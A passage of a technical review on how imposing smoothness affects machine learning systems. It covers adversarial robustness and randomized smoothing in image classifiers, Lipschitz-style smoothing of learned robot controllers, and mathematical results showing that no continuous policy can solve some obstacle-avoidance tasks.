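Over a third of the successful attacks at 8/255 exploited flaws that a better network could avoid, but almost none did at 32/255. Networks can rely on features that people don't notice, so the table doesn't prove that a person would see a new class at 32/255. But the table and the human results at 25/255 together suggest that a network with high robust accuracy at 32/255 would have to ignore much of what distinguishes the classes.

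Few studies have directly tested how large a perturbation can be while leaving a photograph's label unchanged. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a network's label intact, and notes that earlier comparisons between people and networks had not covered such changes.

### How averaging over noise erases small regions

Randomized smoothing, which returns the majority label among many noisy copies of an image, can stop predicting a class entirely, even on unaltered images. If the network assigns only a small region of inputs to a class, most noisy copies of an image in that region fall outside it and get other labels.

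Suppose the correct label in the interval example is "positive" only on a strip 0.4 wide. If the standard deviation of the noise, σ, exceeds about 0.3, more than half of the noisy copies fall outside the strip even when the input is at its center, so the smoothed classifier never returns "positive".

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, showed that regions disappear at lower noise levels when inputs have more dimensions. Noise of strength σ in each of *d* dimensions moves an input by a distance of about σ√*d*. With two classes, a ball-shaped region of radius 1 disappears at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions but at σ = 0.14 in 50. For *c* classes, they proved that a region that fits inside a ball of radius *R* is certain to disappear once

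$$\sigma > \frac{R\sqrt{c}}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A cone-shaped region that extends forever in one direction doesn't disappear, but its tip recedes in proportion to σ. For CIFAR-10, the proof applies even to wide cones, as long as the angle between the cone's axis and its side is less than 83 degrees.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all possible images fit inside a ball of radius √*d*/2. A class whose region lies within that ball has no certifiable inputs once σ reaches 0.708, whatever the number of pixels. Researchers use values of σ up to 1.0. But a network labels all inputs, including meaningless ones far from any photograph, so its regions may extend well beyond the ball. The theorem therefore doesn't show which of a particular network's classes will have no certifiable inputs.

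Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed large differences between classes. Mohapatra and colleagues trained networks on noisy images, as is usual before smoothing, and used the same σ for training and the vote.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean certified radius, correctly labeled images | Mean certified radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
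| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

In the last column, mislabeled images count as having a radius of zero. An engineer who looked only at correctly labeled images would see the guarantee improve up to σ = 3, even though one class had almost vanished.

The smoothed network recognized cats least often. It recognized 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles at σ = 0.12, and 22% of cats and 68% of ships at σ = 1.00. The theory suggests that cats occupy a small or narrow region, but the experiments didn't measure the regions' shapes. Cats may simply be hard to recognize in noise.

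The losses are much worse without training on noisy images. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had zero accuracy. Noisy training helps because it enlarges the regions of compact classes before the vote shrinks them. The two effects don't cancel exactly, and at high noise levels some compact classes can grow so much that they crowd out other classes. When Mohapatra and colleagues trained on more noisy copies of each image at σ = 1.00, ten copies raised the worst class's accuracy from 22% to 28%, but 50 copies lowered it to 3%.

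### Tasks that depend on small details

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, found that robust training did no particular harm to a network that examines CT images. One might expect harm in medical imaging because a scan may differ from a healthy one only in a faint spot a few millimeters wide. The images in this study show a plastic test object with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide that barely stand out from the background. The network outputs a confidence rating from 0 to 3 that an insert is present and marks its position. Human observers supplied the ratings and positions for training.

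The researchers used 30,000 images to train five networks, each time holding back a different fifth of the images for testing. An attack that searches for the smallest effective perturbation changed the original networks' ratings in 52% of cases. That rate fell to 7% after adversarial training on the rating task and to 12.5% after training on both tasks. Scores on a combined measure of detection and localization did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and the results stayed close to those of human observers.

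The evidence is limited because a plastic object is much more uniform than a patient. The researchers also compared the networks across radiation doses rather than insert sizes, so they could have missed a loss confined to the 3 mm inserts. They didn't test whether the robust networks detect an insert added within the perturbation budget, which would be the direct test for invariance errors.

*SORA* (2026), which presents a faster form of adversarial training, uses a smaller perturbation budget for grayscale images of tissue (3/255) than for its other datasets (8/255), as a precaution against changing the tissue images' true labels.

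Robust training works less well when the categories are finer. The photographs in CIFAR-100 are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but they are sorted into 100 classes instead of ten. One method appears on RobustBench for both datasets, with the same network design, 50 million artificial training images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, its standard accuracy is 93.25% and its robust accuracy is 70.69%, so attacks overturn 24% of its correct answers. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies are 75.22% and 42.66%, so attacks overturn 43%.

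The gap between robust and ordinary networks is also wider on CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of the two kinds of network, gives reference accuracies of 99.44% for CIFAR-10 and 92.12% for CIFAR-100. The robust network is 6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17 points lower on CIFAR-100. Part of this difference comes from the reference networks' different designs and from CIFAR-100 having only a tenth as many photographs per class. But *VanillaBench* also found that robust networks were substantially less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

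For still finer distinctions, such as bird species, human tests have measured whether people notice a perturbation rather than whether it changes the label. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which people judged whether someone had altered bird photographs with perturbations of up to 8/255. A person may notice a perturbation that leaves the species obvious, or miss one that erases the mark experts use to tell two species apart.

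Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labeled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained ones labeled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog reduces contrast, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences in brightness may miss the faint outlines that remain. Croce and colleagues cite a different explanation, based on how coarse or fine the affected patterns are. They add that adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of image damage in the benchmark.

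## Smoothing the movements of learned robot controllers

The case for demanding smooth behavior is strongest in robot control. A classifier labels a photograph once, but a robot's policy may choose a new action 50 times a second and send each one to motors that take time to respond. If successive actions differ sharply for no good reason, the robot shakes, wastes energy and may fall.

### Why learned controllers jitter

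Mysore and colleagues reproduced jitter in a task without noise or complicated physics. The policy has to move a number to a goal value. At each step it observes the gap and chooses how much to add or subtract, so the best action equals the gap. The learned policies instead added or subtracted nearly the maximum amount each time. Suppose the maximum is 1 and the number is 0.1 below the goal. Adding 1 overshoots the goal by 0.9, subtracting 1 restores the gap of 0.1, and the cycle repeats. The policies learned this behavior early in training, because it closes large gaps quickly, and kept it.

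Training in simulation, where most robots learn, encourages jerky movement. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that simulated motors can produce any torque at any moment. Rapid reversals therefore have no drawback in simulation, but real motors can't follow them. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) adds that switching between extremes may be the best strategy in a simulator, but on a real aircraft the high currents wear out the actuators.

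The network itself also contributes to jerky movement. In *LipsNet*, Song, Duan and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the high Lipschitz constant of ordinary policy networks, which turns small differences in the measured state into large differences in action.

Engineers have two older methods for smoothing a robot's movements. One is a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from the commands before they reach the motors. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained policy, the policy overcompensated for the unfamiliar delay the filters introduced, and one filter caused a complete loss of control. The other method is to penalize abrupt actions in the reward. This often works, but engineers have to retune the penalties for each robot, and the policy learns about them only indirectly, through trial and error.

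### Penalizing differences between actions

CAPS, the method that Mysore and colleagues used on their drone, puts the penalties directly into the training objective. If *J* is the usual objective and π(*s*) the action in state *s*, training maximizes

$$J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t)\|.$$

The first penalty compares the actions in two successive states. The second compares the actions in the current state and a similar state *s̄*, which the method creates by adding random noise about as large as the expected sensor error. The two λ values set the strength of the penalties.

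The drone had to rotate at the rates its pilot commanded. Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller, relied on an elaborate reward to discourage jitter. The table gives results from real flights.

| Controller | Average tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, tuned by a standard procedure | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Penalty over time only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
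| Penalty between similar states only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 |

CAPS used much less power than Neuroflight but nearly doubled the tracking error. Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable. CAPS was also more dependable, since all the controllers they trained with it could fly, compared with only a handful of Neuroflight's. But the conventional controller tracked as accurately as Neuroflight on about a third of the current, so accurate flight did not require jitter, and CAPS probably lost more accuracy than it had to.

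### From global to local limits

*L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) showed that CAPS can fail badly. The tests used four simulated tasks with noisy measurements: swinging a pole upright and balancing it, reaching for a target with an arm, hopping on one leg, and walking on four legs. The table gives the average return (total reward per attempt).

| Task | No smoothing | CAPS | L2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up | 650 | 240 | 694 |
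| Reacher | 14.7 | −1.6 | 15.4 |
| Hopper | 1,562 | 762 | 2,092 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,724 | 911 | 2,763 |

With CAPS, the Ant's actions changed by an average of 0.002 per step, compared with 0.635 without smoothing, so the policy's output was almost constant. The penalty over time applies to every change between consecutive actions along the robot's path, and a policy can minimize it by never changing its action. Swing-up, however, requires the policy to switch from swinging the pole to balancing it.

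These failures depend on the settings. Kobayashi took the penalty strengths from the published CAPS code and did not tune them for each task. In later tests by Kwak and Hwang (*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, 2026), CAPS raised the return on Ant from 1,434 to 2,185 but lowered the return on Hopper from 2,902 to 2,362. A single penalty strength for the whole task must be weak enough to allow fast responses when they are needed, which leaves less smoothing the rest of the time.

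L2C2 replaces the global limit with a local one, so that the policy can be steep in one region and flat in another. It demands similar actions only in a small region around each step the robot takes. If the robot moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the method samples a state

$$\tilde{s} = s + (s' - s)\,u,$$

where *u* contains a random number between −1 and 1 for each measurement. Suppose a joint's angle goes from 30 to 32 degrees in one step. The sampled angle then lies between 28 and 32 degrees. The penalty is the difference between the policy's behavior at *s* and at *s̃*, multiplied by the weight

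$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\|u\|_\infty + \nu}.$$

The small constant ν keeps the weight finite. In Kobayashi's experiments, a sample very close to *s* counted up to 100 times as much as one at the edge of the region. The next state *s′* lies at the edge, so the action can still change from one step to the next. In principle the best action may jump, but Kobayashi considers this rare in practice.

### Three repairs to L2C2

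L2C2 avoided the failures of CAPS partly because it did little smoothing. On the Ant benchmark, the average change in action fell only from 0.635 to 0.531. Kobayashi and Yamanaka, in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, traced the weak smoothing to three faults that reduced the penalty where it mattered most.

The first fault is in the weight, which depends on the largest random number in *u*. With many measurements, this largest value is almost always close to 1. With 100 measurements it averages 0.99, so nearly every sample gets the minimum weight. The repair raises this largest value to a power that grows with the number of measurements. For 100 measurements and the experiments' settings, the power is about 90, which turns 0.99 into 0.40 and makes the weight about 2.4 times the minimum.

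The second fault concerns the comparison between the two behaviors. During training, a policy gives each possible action a probability. L2C2 compared the probabilities at *s* and *s̃* with the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. If the two behaviors already differ almost completely, a slight improvement barely changes the distance, so training gets no useful signal from the worst cases. Kobayashi and Yamanaka switched to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. They estimate it from sampled actions as the average of

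$$\ln\frac{p}{q} + \frac{q}{p} - 1,$$

where *p* and *q* are an action's probabilities at *s̃* and *s*. This expression is zero when the probabilities match and positive otherwise.

The third fault is that L2C2 averaged the penalties over all the sampled steps, while a Lipschitz limit concerns the steepest case. The repaired version combines the penalties ℓ with their weights *w* as

$$T \ln \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i \ell_i}{T}\right),$$

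where *T* is their average. Suppose four weighted penalties are 1, 1, 1 and 5, with an average of 2. Under plain averaging, each has a quarter of the influence on training. Under the new formula, the largest has 71%.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the repaired method on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms. It smoothed the actions in all six combinations and improved performance in five, the exception being one of the two Hopper tests. The original L2C2 had almost no effect on smoothness. Adding any single repair to it helped little, and removing any one from the new version made the results markedly worse. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suggest that L2C2's earlier successes came from its additional smoothing of the value function, the estimate of future reward that guides training. This explanation doesn't fit Kobayashi's 2022 results well, because switching off the value-function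 smoothing had made little difference.

They also trained a walking policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and gave the real robot six velocity commands with short pauses between them. Over ten trials, the smoothed policy followed the commands about as accurately as the ordinary one, with less joint torque, less energy and softer footfalls. When they removed the pauses and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over under the ordinary policy but kept walking under the smoothed one. This second test is a video demonstration with no reported success rate, but it shows that smoothing need not make a robot slow to react to a sudden command.

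### A learned limit inside the network

Song and colleagues built the limit into the network, so that most learning algorithms can use it without other changes. LipsNet computes an ordinary output *f*(*s*), measures how steeply that output changes with the state, and rescales it:

$$\pi(s) = K(s)\,\frac{f(s)}{\|\nabla f(s)\| + \epsilon}.$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero. If the output has a slope of 10 and *K* is 2, LipsNet divides the output by about 10 and multiplies it by 2, which brings the slope to about 2. *K* can be one number for all states, or a second small network can compute it from the state. Training penalizes large values of *K*, so the limit loosens only where a faster response earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies the same idea to walking robots.

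LipsNet++, the 2025 successor to LipsNet, handles measurement noise and the controller's steepness separately. It splits the measurements into slow and fast components, filters out noise, and penalizes the slope of the controller that receives the filtered measurements.

The controller has to compute the slope every time the robot acts, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider a serious drawback for small onboard computers. The benefits also vary. Song and colleagues reported that LipsNet produced significantly smoother actions than an ordinary network. In Kwak and Hwang's tests on two simulated walking tasks, LipsNet made the actions 2% smoother on one and 11% rougher on the other, and lowered the return on both. Combining LipsNet with CAPS, as in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024), made the actions smoother on both tasks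 than LipsNet alone did.

### A gradient penalty for humanoids

Chen and colleagues took a simpler approach for humanoid robots. Their Lipschitz-constrained policies maximize

$$J - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s)\|^2\right],$$

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and the average covers the states and actions that occur in training. The penalty is large if a slight change in the state makes the chosen action much more or less likely. For a single action that follows a bell curve of fixed width σ around an average μ(*s*), it equals the squared slope of μ divided by σ². With σ = 0.5, a slope of 3 costs 36 and a slope of 1.5 costs 9.

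The derivation starts from a strict limit on the slope in every state. Because nobody can check every state, Chen and colleagues replaced the maximum slope with an average. They also replaced the strict limit with a penalty of fixed strength. The result discourages steep responses but doesn't rule them out.

They compared the method with the older remedies in simulation. Jitter here measures how abruptly the action's acceleration changes.

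| Method | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| Gradient penalty | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |

The gradient penalty cut jitter by 92% and energy use by 42%, but it also lowered the return by 10%. The real loss in performance is probably smaller, because the unsmoothed policy's higher return relied on torques that real motors can't deliver. Chen and colleagues ran their smoothed policies on several real humanoids without further training.

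*DAMP* (2026) still adds the penalty to the training of a humanoid's walking policy. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) limits the network's layers instead.

One weakness is that the penalty accounts only for infinitely small changes in the state. A policy can be flat at each state it visits but steep a short distance away, and sensor noise may shift the measured state into the steep region. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suggest that this caused the jitter they saw when they used the penalty to balance a double pendulum with noisy measurements.

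### Different limits for different directions

A humanoid may need to hold its height firmly while yielding to a sideways push. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) therefore sets limits on stiffness that depend on the direction, instead of limiting the policy's slope.

The policy sends each joint a target angle, and a simple motor controller pulls the joint toward the target like a spring of stiffness *K*<sub>p</sub>. If someone pushes the joint, the policy notices and moves the target. For a single joint, the total stiffness is

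$$K_{eq} = K_p\,(1 - \alpha J),$$

where *J* is the slope of the policy's output with respect to the joint's angle and α is a fixed scale, 0.25 in the experiments. Suppose *K*<sub>p</sub> is 100. If *J* is −2, the policy resists the push and the stiffness rises to 150. If *J* is 2, the target moves with the push and the stiffness falls to 50. An ordinary Lipschitz limit forces *J* toward zero, which can only bring the stiffness toward 100. A softer joint needs a policy that reacts more strongly, in the right direction.

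He and Nakamura specify a maximum stiffness for each direction of movement, for example 200 newtons per metre horizontally and 20,000 vertically for the robot's center of mass. They convert these values into limits for the joints and penalize any excess during training. In simulation, they pushed down on one of the robot's hands with a force of 40 newtons. With a limit of 1,000 newtons per metre, the measured stiffness was about 1,000, but with a limit of 200 it was about 400, twice the limit.

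On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, He and Nakamura tied a 2.5 kg weight to one hand and dropped the weight. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a policy without the limits. When the robot stepped on foam pads, its body rotation fluctuated about half as much as with the comparison policy. That policy was easy to beat because they had removed its penalty on action jitter and weakened its other smoothness rewards.

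Smoother commands did not always produce smoother motion. In simulated walking, the soft setting reduced action jitter by 23% compared with the unlimited policy but increased jitter in joint speeds by 21%. He and Nakamura conclude that the legs worked harder to keep the yielding body balanced.

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, capped joint acceleration at 20 radians per second squared in the upper body and 600 in the lower, because legs must react quickly to uneven ground while arms and shoulders should stay steady to carry a load. When a joint approaches or exceeds its limit in training, the attempt may end at random, and the policy then earns no further reward from it.

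On a real G1, this reduced average upper-body joint acceleration from 3.82 to 1.75, compared with a policy trained with smoothness rewards, and the lower body also became slightly smoother. In simulation, the return for following velocity commands was 39.02 with only a light smoothness penalty, 35.00 with separate limits and 30.73 with the gradient penalty. Enforcing the limits more strictly raised the average velocity error from 0.30 to 0.38 metres per second.

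### When smoothing helps and when it hurts

A sharp change in action is not always jitter. Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, tries to tell the two apart by whether the previous state made the change predictable. A second output of the policy network, π<sub>P</sub>, learns to predict the next action, and the policy pays a penalty for departing from the prediction:

$$L_S = \|\pi(s_t) - \pi_P(s_{t-1})\|^2.$$

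Suppose a hopping robot stiffens its leg on landing. If the previous state shows that the foot is about to touch the ground, the prediction can include the stiffening, and the penalty is small. New sensor noise can't be predicted from the previous state, so the policy is penalized for reacting to it.

Another penalty, which Kwak and Hwang took from an earlier method, targets reversals. If *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are two successive changes in the action, the penalty is

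$$L_T = \left\|\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\tanh(d_1 + d_2) + \epsilon}\right\|^2.$$

The actions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 rise steadily and receive no penalty, while 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 receive a large one because the numerator is −0.4 and the denominator is close to zero.

The table compares policies trained using PPO, a common learning algorithm, with and without ASAP. The roughness score is the average strength of the action's fluctuations, with faster ones counting more.

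| Simulated task | Return, ordinary | Return, ASAP | Roughness, ordinary | Roughness, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,434 | 2,574 | 1.497 | 1.092 |
| Walker (two legs) | 2,654 | 3,128 | 1.764 | 0.345 |
| Hopper | 2,902 | 2,691 | 1.709 | 0.179 |
| Pendulum | −169 | −179 | 0.383 | 0.318 |

Kwak and Hwang attribute the loss on Hopper to excessive smoothing at moments that need rapid changes. The loss is small compared with the standard deviation between attempts, which was about 1,000. With a different learning algorithm, ASAP slightly raised the return on Hopper.

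Smoothing improves performance most clearly when jitter itself hinders the task. When a simulated robot arm had to reach a target and stay there, ASAP reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. ASAP did not significantly change the return when a robot hand had to turn a cube or a four-legged robot had to cross rough ground.

Smoothing tends to lower performance when the reward favors speed. CAPS lowered the return on a pendulum task for three of the four learning algorithms that Mysore and colleagues tried, because the smoother policies took longer to reach the goal. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that strengthening the repaired L2C2 lowered the return on Ant, which rewards fast movement. ASAP raised the return on the same kind of task, so the outcome also depends on the smoothing method and its strength.

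Smoothing also changes what a policy tries during training. Kobayashi attributes L2C2's gain on Hopper to fewer reckless actions that ended in a fall. On Ant, the same caution sometimes delayed or prevented learning. When an arm had to lift a cube, ASAP barely changed the average return but doubled the standard deviation, because some training runs never learned the task properly. The smoothed Go2 policy followed commands less accurately than the ordinary one after 8,000 rounds of training but caught up by 20,000, so a short training run can exaggerate how much smoothing reduces accuracy.

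## Control tasks that no continuous policy can solve

In robot control the best action usually changes gradually with the state, so smoothing often does little harm. An obstacle that a vehicle can pass on either side is an exception. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, gave the example of a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road. The car should steer left if it is left of center and right if it is right of center. As the car's starting position shifts from left to right, a continuous policy must pass through every action in between, including driving straight ahead, so some cars that start near the center hit the tree.

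### How wide the collision band is

Suppose the car moves forward at a constant speed and reaches the tree after *T* seconds. Let *y* be its sideways position relative to the center line. The car hits the tree if *y* is between −*w* and *w* at time *T*. The policy sets the car's sideways velocity, which has a Lipschitz constant of *L* with respect to *y*. If *L* is 1 per second, two cars whose *y* values differ by 1 cm have sideways velocities that differ by at most 1 cm per second.

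The gap between two cars can therefore grow at a rate of at most *L* times its current size. If they start a distance *d*<sub>0</sub> apart, their distance after *T* seconds is at most

$$d_0\,e^{LT}.$$

Now suppose that some starting positions lead the car past the tree on the left and others on the right. The final position varies continuously with the starting position, so one start leads exactly to −*w* and another exactly to *w*. These two cars end up 2*w* apart, so they must have started at least

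$$2w\,e^{-LT}$$

apart. Cars can't change their order, because two cars at the same position would move identically from then on. Every car that starts between these two therefore ends between −*w* and *w* and hits the tree.

For *w* = 1 metre and *T* = 5 seconds, the minimum width of this collision band is:

| *L* (per second) | Minimum width of the band |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 cm |
| 1 | 1.3 cm |
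| 2 | 0.09 mm |
| 5 | 0.03 nanometres, less than the width of an atom |

The band shrinks as the policy gets steeper, but it never vanishes while *L* is finite. The bound also holds for a policy that changes over time, as long as its steepness never exceeds *L*.

A very steep continuous policy has a negligible collision band, so continuity alone does little harm. The harm comes from the limit on steepness that smoothing methods impose. Halving *L* from 2 to 1 makes the minimum band about 150 times wider. Seeing the tree 10 seconds ahead instead of 5 brings the minimum back to 0.09 mm with *L* = 1.

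### What loops around an obstacle prove

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved two general theorems about such tasks. They consider a system that must reach a goal region by a deadline without entering a forbidden region. They call a policy feasible if it achieves this from every permitted starting state.

The proofs use the fact that some loops, like an elastic band lying on the floor around a pillar, can't shrink to a point without crossing an obstacle. If a robot starts at every point of a loop and all the robots follow the same continuous policy, neighboring robots stay close together, so the robots always form a loop. If none of them hits the pillar, the loop never crosses it. By the deadline they are all in the goal region, which contains no obstacle, so the loop can shrink to a point there. A feasible continuous policy can therefore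 exist only if every loop of starting points can shrink to a point without crossing the pillar.

If the permitted starts surround the pillar, they contain a loop that can't shrink, and no continuous policy is feasible.

If the starts all lie in front of the pillar, a continuous policy may be feasible but unable to follow the best routes. Suppose some of these routes pass the pillar on the left and others on the right. A left-hand route and a right-hand route, joined across the starting area and the goal region, form a loop around the pillar, so no continuous policy can follow them all.

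### When a continuous policy can still be safe

A continuous policy can avoid the tree by always passing on the left, but some cars then move farther than they need to. In the example above, a car that starts 0.9 metres to the right of center must move 1.9 metres left instead of 0.1 metres right.

Lamport considered this solution and found it impractical, because no driver will go to the right of a tree at the right-hand edge of the road. A car can pass such a tree only on the left, and a tree at the left-hand edge only on the right. A continuous policy that covers every tree position must therefore change sides somewhere in between, so there is again a band of positions where the car hits the tree.

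Always traveling in the same direction also fails when the possible starting positions surround the obstacle. Suppose a robot in a ring-shaped corridor must reach a door and always travels clockwise. A robot at the door must stay there, so under a continuous policy a robot just past the door sets off very slowly. The closer to the door it starts, the longer its lap takes, and no deadline is long enough for every starting position.

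Another option is to give up the deadline. Lamport's driver can slow down according to how close the car will come to the tree, and stop before hitting it. The car then never crashes, but it may stand there for a long time before it goes left or right.

Stopping doesn't help a driver who is waiting at a railway crossing and must decide whether to cross before the train arrives. Lamport also considered an airplane, which can't stop, flying toward a balloon that it can pass on either side, above or below. Suppose the airplane passes east of the balloon whenever it starts far enough east, and likewise for west, above and below. Under a continuous policy, some starting positions then lead to a collision. Zou and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, because a loop around a balloon can slip off it in three dimensions. The theorems' conditions are sufficient to rule out a continuous policy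 but not necessary.

### Training a policy to jump

Zou and colleagues developed a learning method called MUPO, whose policy network outputs two actions and a probability for each. The controller carries out the more probable one. Suppose a car is heading toward an obstacle, and the network gives a 51% probability to steering 0.1 radians left and 49% to steering 0.1 radians right. The car steers left. If a tiny change in position reverses the probabilities, it steers right. A policy that averaged the two actions, weighted by probability, would drive the car almost straight at the obstacle.

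Each proposal still varies smoothly with the state, because MUPO limits the network's Lipschitz constant to 1. The jump comes only from the choice between proposals. Training with the usual objective tends to find one good action and miss others, so MUPO adds a term that rewards covering all the good actions. The term's weight falls from 1 to 0 during training.

The researchers tested MUPO in two simulated driving tasks. In one, the car had to go around a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In the other, a vehicle approached from the left at constant speed, and the car had to either speed up and pass ahead of it or slow down and let it pass. In the usual tests from random starts, a continuous policy earned about the same return as MUPO's policy and seemed safe.

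Zou and colleagues then started the car in the obstacle task from three positions, at the center and 1 cm to either side of it. MUPO's policy switched abruptly between passing left and passing right. The continuous policy's steering changed gradually across the three starts, and it violated the safety constraint. They acknowledge that the dangerous starts make up a tiny fraction of all possible states, which explains why random tests miss them. If the band of dangerous starts is 1 cm wide and the test starts are spread over 3 metres, only about one test in 300 will hit it.

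Zou and colleagues also ran both kinds of policy on a real mobile robot, which moved at 0.3 metres per second toward a square obstacle. Under the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the center. Under MUPO's policy, the robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. They don't report the number of runs, so the experiment confirms that the collision can happen on a real robot but not how often it does.

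Policies that need jumps usually need only a few. Similarly, *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes how, when the task itself varies, for example when the floor becomes more slippery, the best policy usually changes gradually, with occasional jumps.

### What control theory already knew

Zou and colleagues write that they are the first to identify the mechanism behind these failures. However, Lamport's tree example is 40 years older than their paper, and control theorists had studied the underlying mathematics since the 1980s. The paper cites none of this earlier work.

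A central result, due to Roger Brockett in 1983, is that a continuous policy can stabilize a system at a point only if the system can produce every sufficiently small velocity, in every direction (as stated in de Sa and Ames, 2026, *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*). Suppose a vehicle on a line must settle at a target. Its velocity must point right when it is to the left of the target and left when it is to the right, so under a continuous policy the velocity takes every small value in between. Brockett extended this observation to any number of dimensions.

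A shopping cart fails this test. In Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization*, a survey from 1999, the cart's position (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) and orientation θ change according to

$$\dot{x}_1 = u_1\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = u_1\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = u_2,$$

where *u*<sub>1</sub> is the driving command and *u*<sub>2</sub> the turning command. When θ is close to zero, the cart can't have a sideways velocity without a forward velocity, because its wheels don't slide. No continuous policy based only on the cart's state can therefore park it stably at a given position and orientation, although a person can easily push it there. A cart standing directly beside its target must first turn one way or the other, and at some orientation the choice has to jump.

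A continuous policy can park such a cart if its actions can also depend on time, as Jean-Michel Coron proved for a broad class of systems. Time dependence doesn't help with the tree, because the collision band exists even for policies that change over time.

Obstacles create a separate problem, which Sontag illustrates with a dog that must run around a barrier to reach a cat. By a theorem of John Milnor, if a continuous policy steers a system stably to a point, the set of starting points from which it succeeds can't have a hole in it. Because the barrier leaves a hole in the floor space, the policy must fail from some starting points. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) explains that in a standard model of robot navigation with round obstacles, each obstacle creates at least one extra point where the robot can come to rest. *A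 Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019) called the obstruction "well known".

The problem was also known in reinforcement learning. De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, trained vehicles to pass an obstacle on either side and showed that the vehicles could crash when they started from the center. They also noted that learning opposite actions for nearby states is hard because networks are generally continuous. Zou and colleagues added two theorems for learned policies with safety constraints and a deadline, and a method for training a single network whose output jumps.

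Later work has extended Brockett's condition from reaching a target to staying safe. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) gives a test for whether a continuous policy can keep a system out of a forbidden region. De Sa and Ames derived simpler tests for control barrier functions, which engineers use to define a safe region and choose commands that keep a system inside it. *Obstructions to asymptotic stabilization* (2022) points out that such tests save engineers from searching for a policy that doesn't exist.

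Even if a system passes Brockett's test, a policy that stabilizes it can't always be as gentle as an engineer would like. *Brockett Openness Profiles and Gain-Limited Feedback Stabilization* (2026) shows that the mathematics behind this yes-or-no test also limits how quickly a stabilizing policy's commands can grow or decay in strength near the target.

### How noise defeats a jump

A discontinuous policy can fail at its jump when measurements are noisy. Suppose a car heading toward a tree is 1 cm to the left of center, but its sensor places it 1 cm to the right. The policy steers right, and the car crosses the center line. If the sensor then wrongly places the car on the left, the policy steers left. Repeated errors can make the car zigzag along the center line into the tree. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering.

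In simulations by de Priester and colleagues, a vehicle that started on the center line crashed in this way. The policy steered left on one side of the line and right on the other, and the researchers added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured sideways position, on a track 3 units wide. Vehicles that started 0.15 units from the center passed the obstacle. In another task, a point had to travel around a circle to a target. Under similar noise, it got stuck on the side opposite the target, where the clockwise and counterclockwise routes are equally good.

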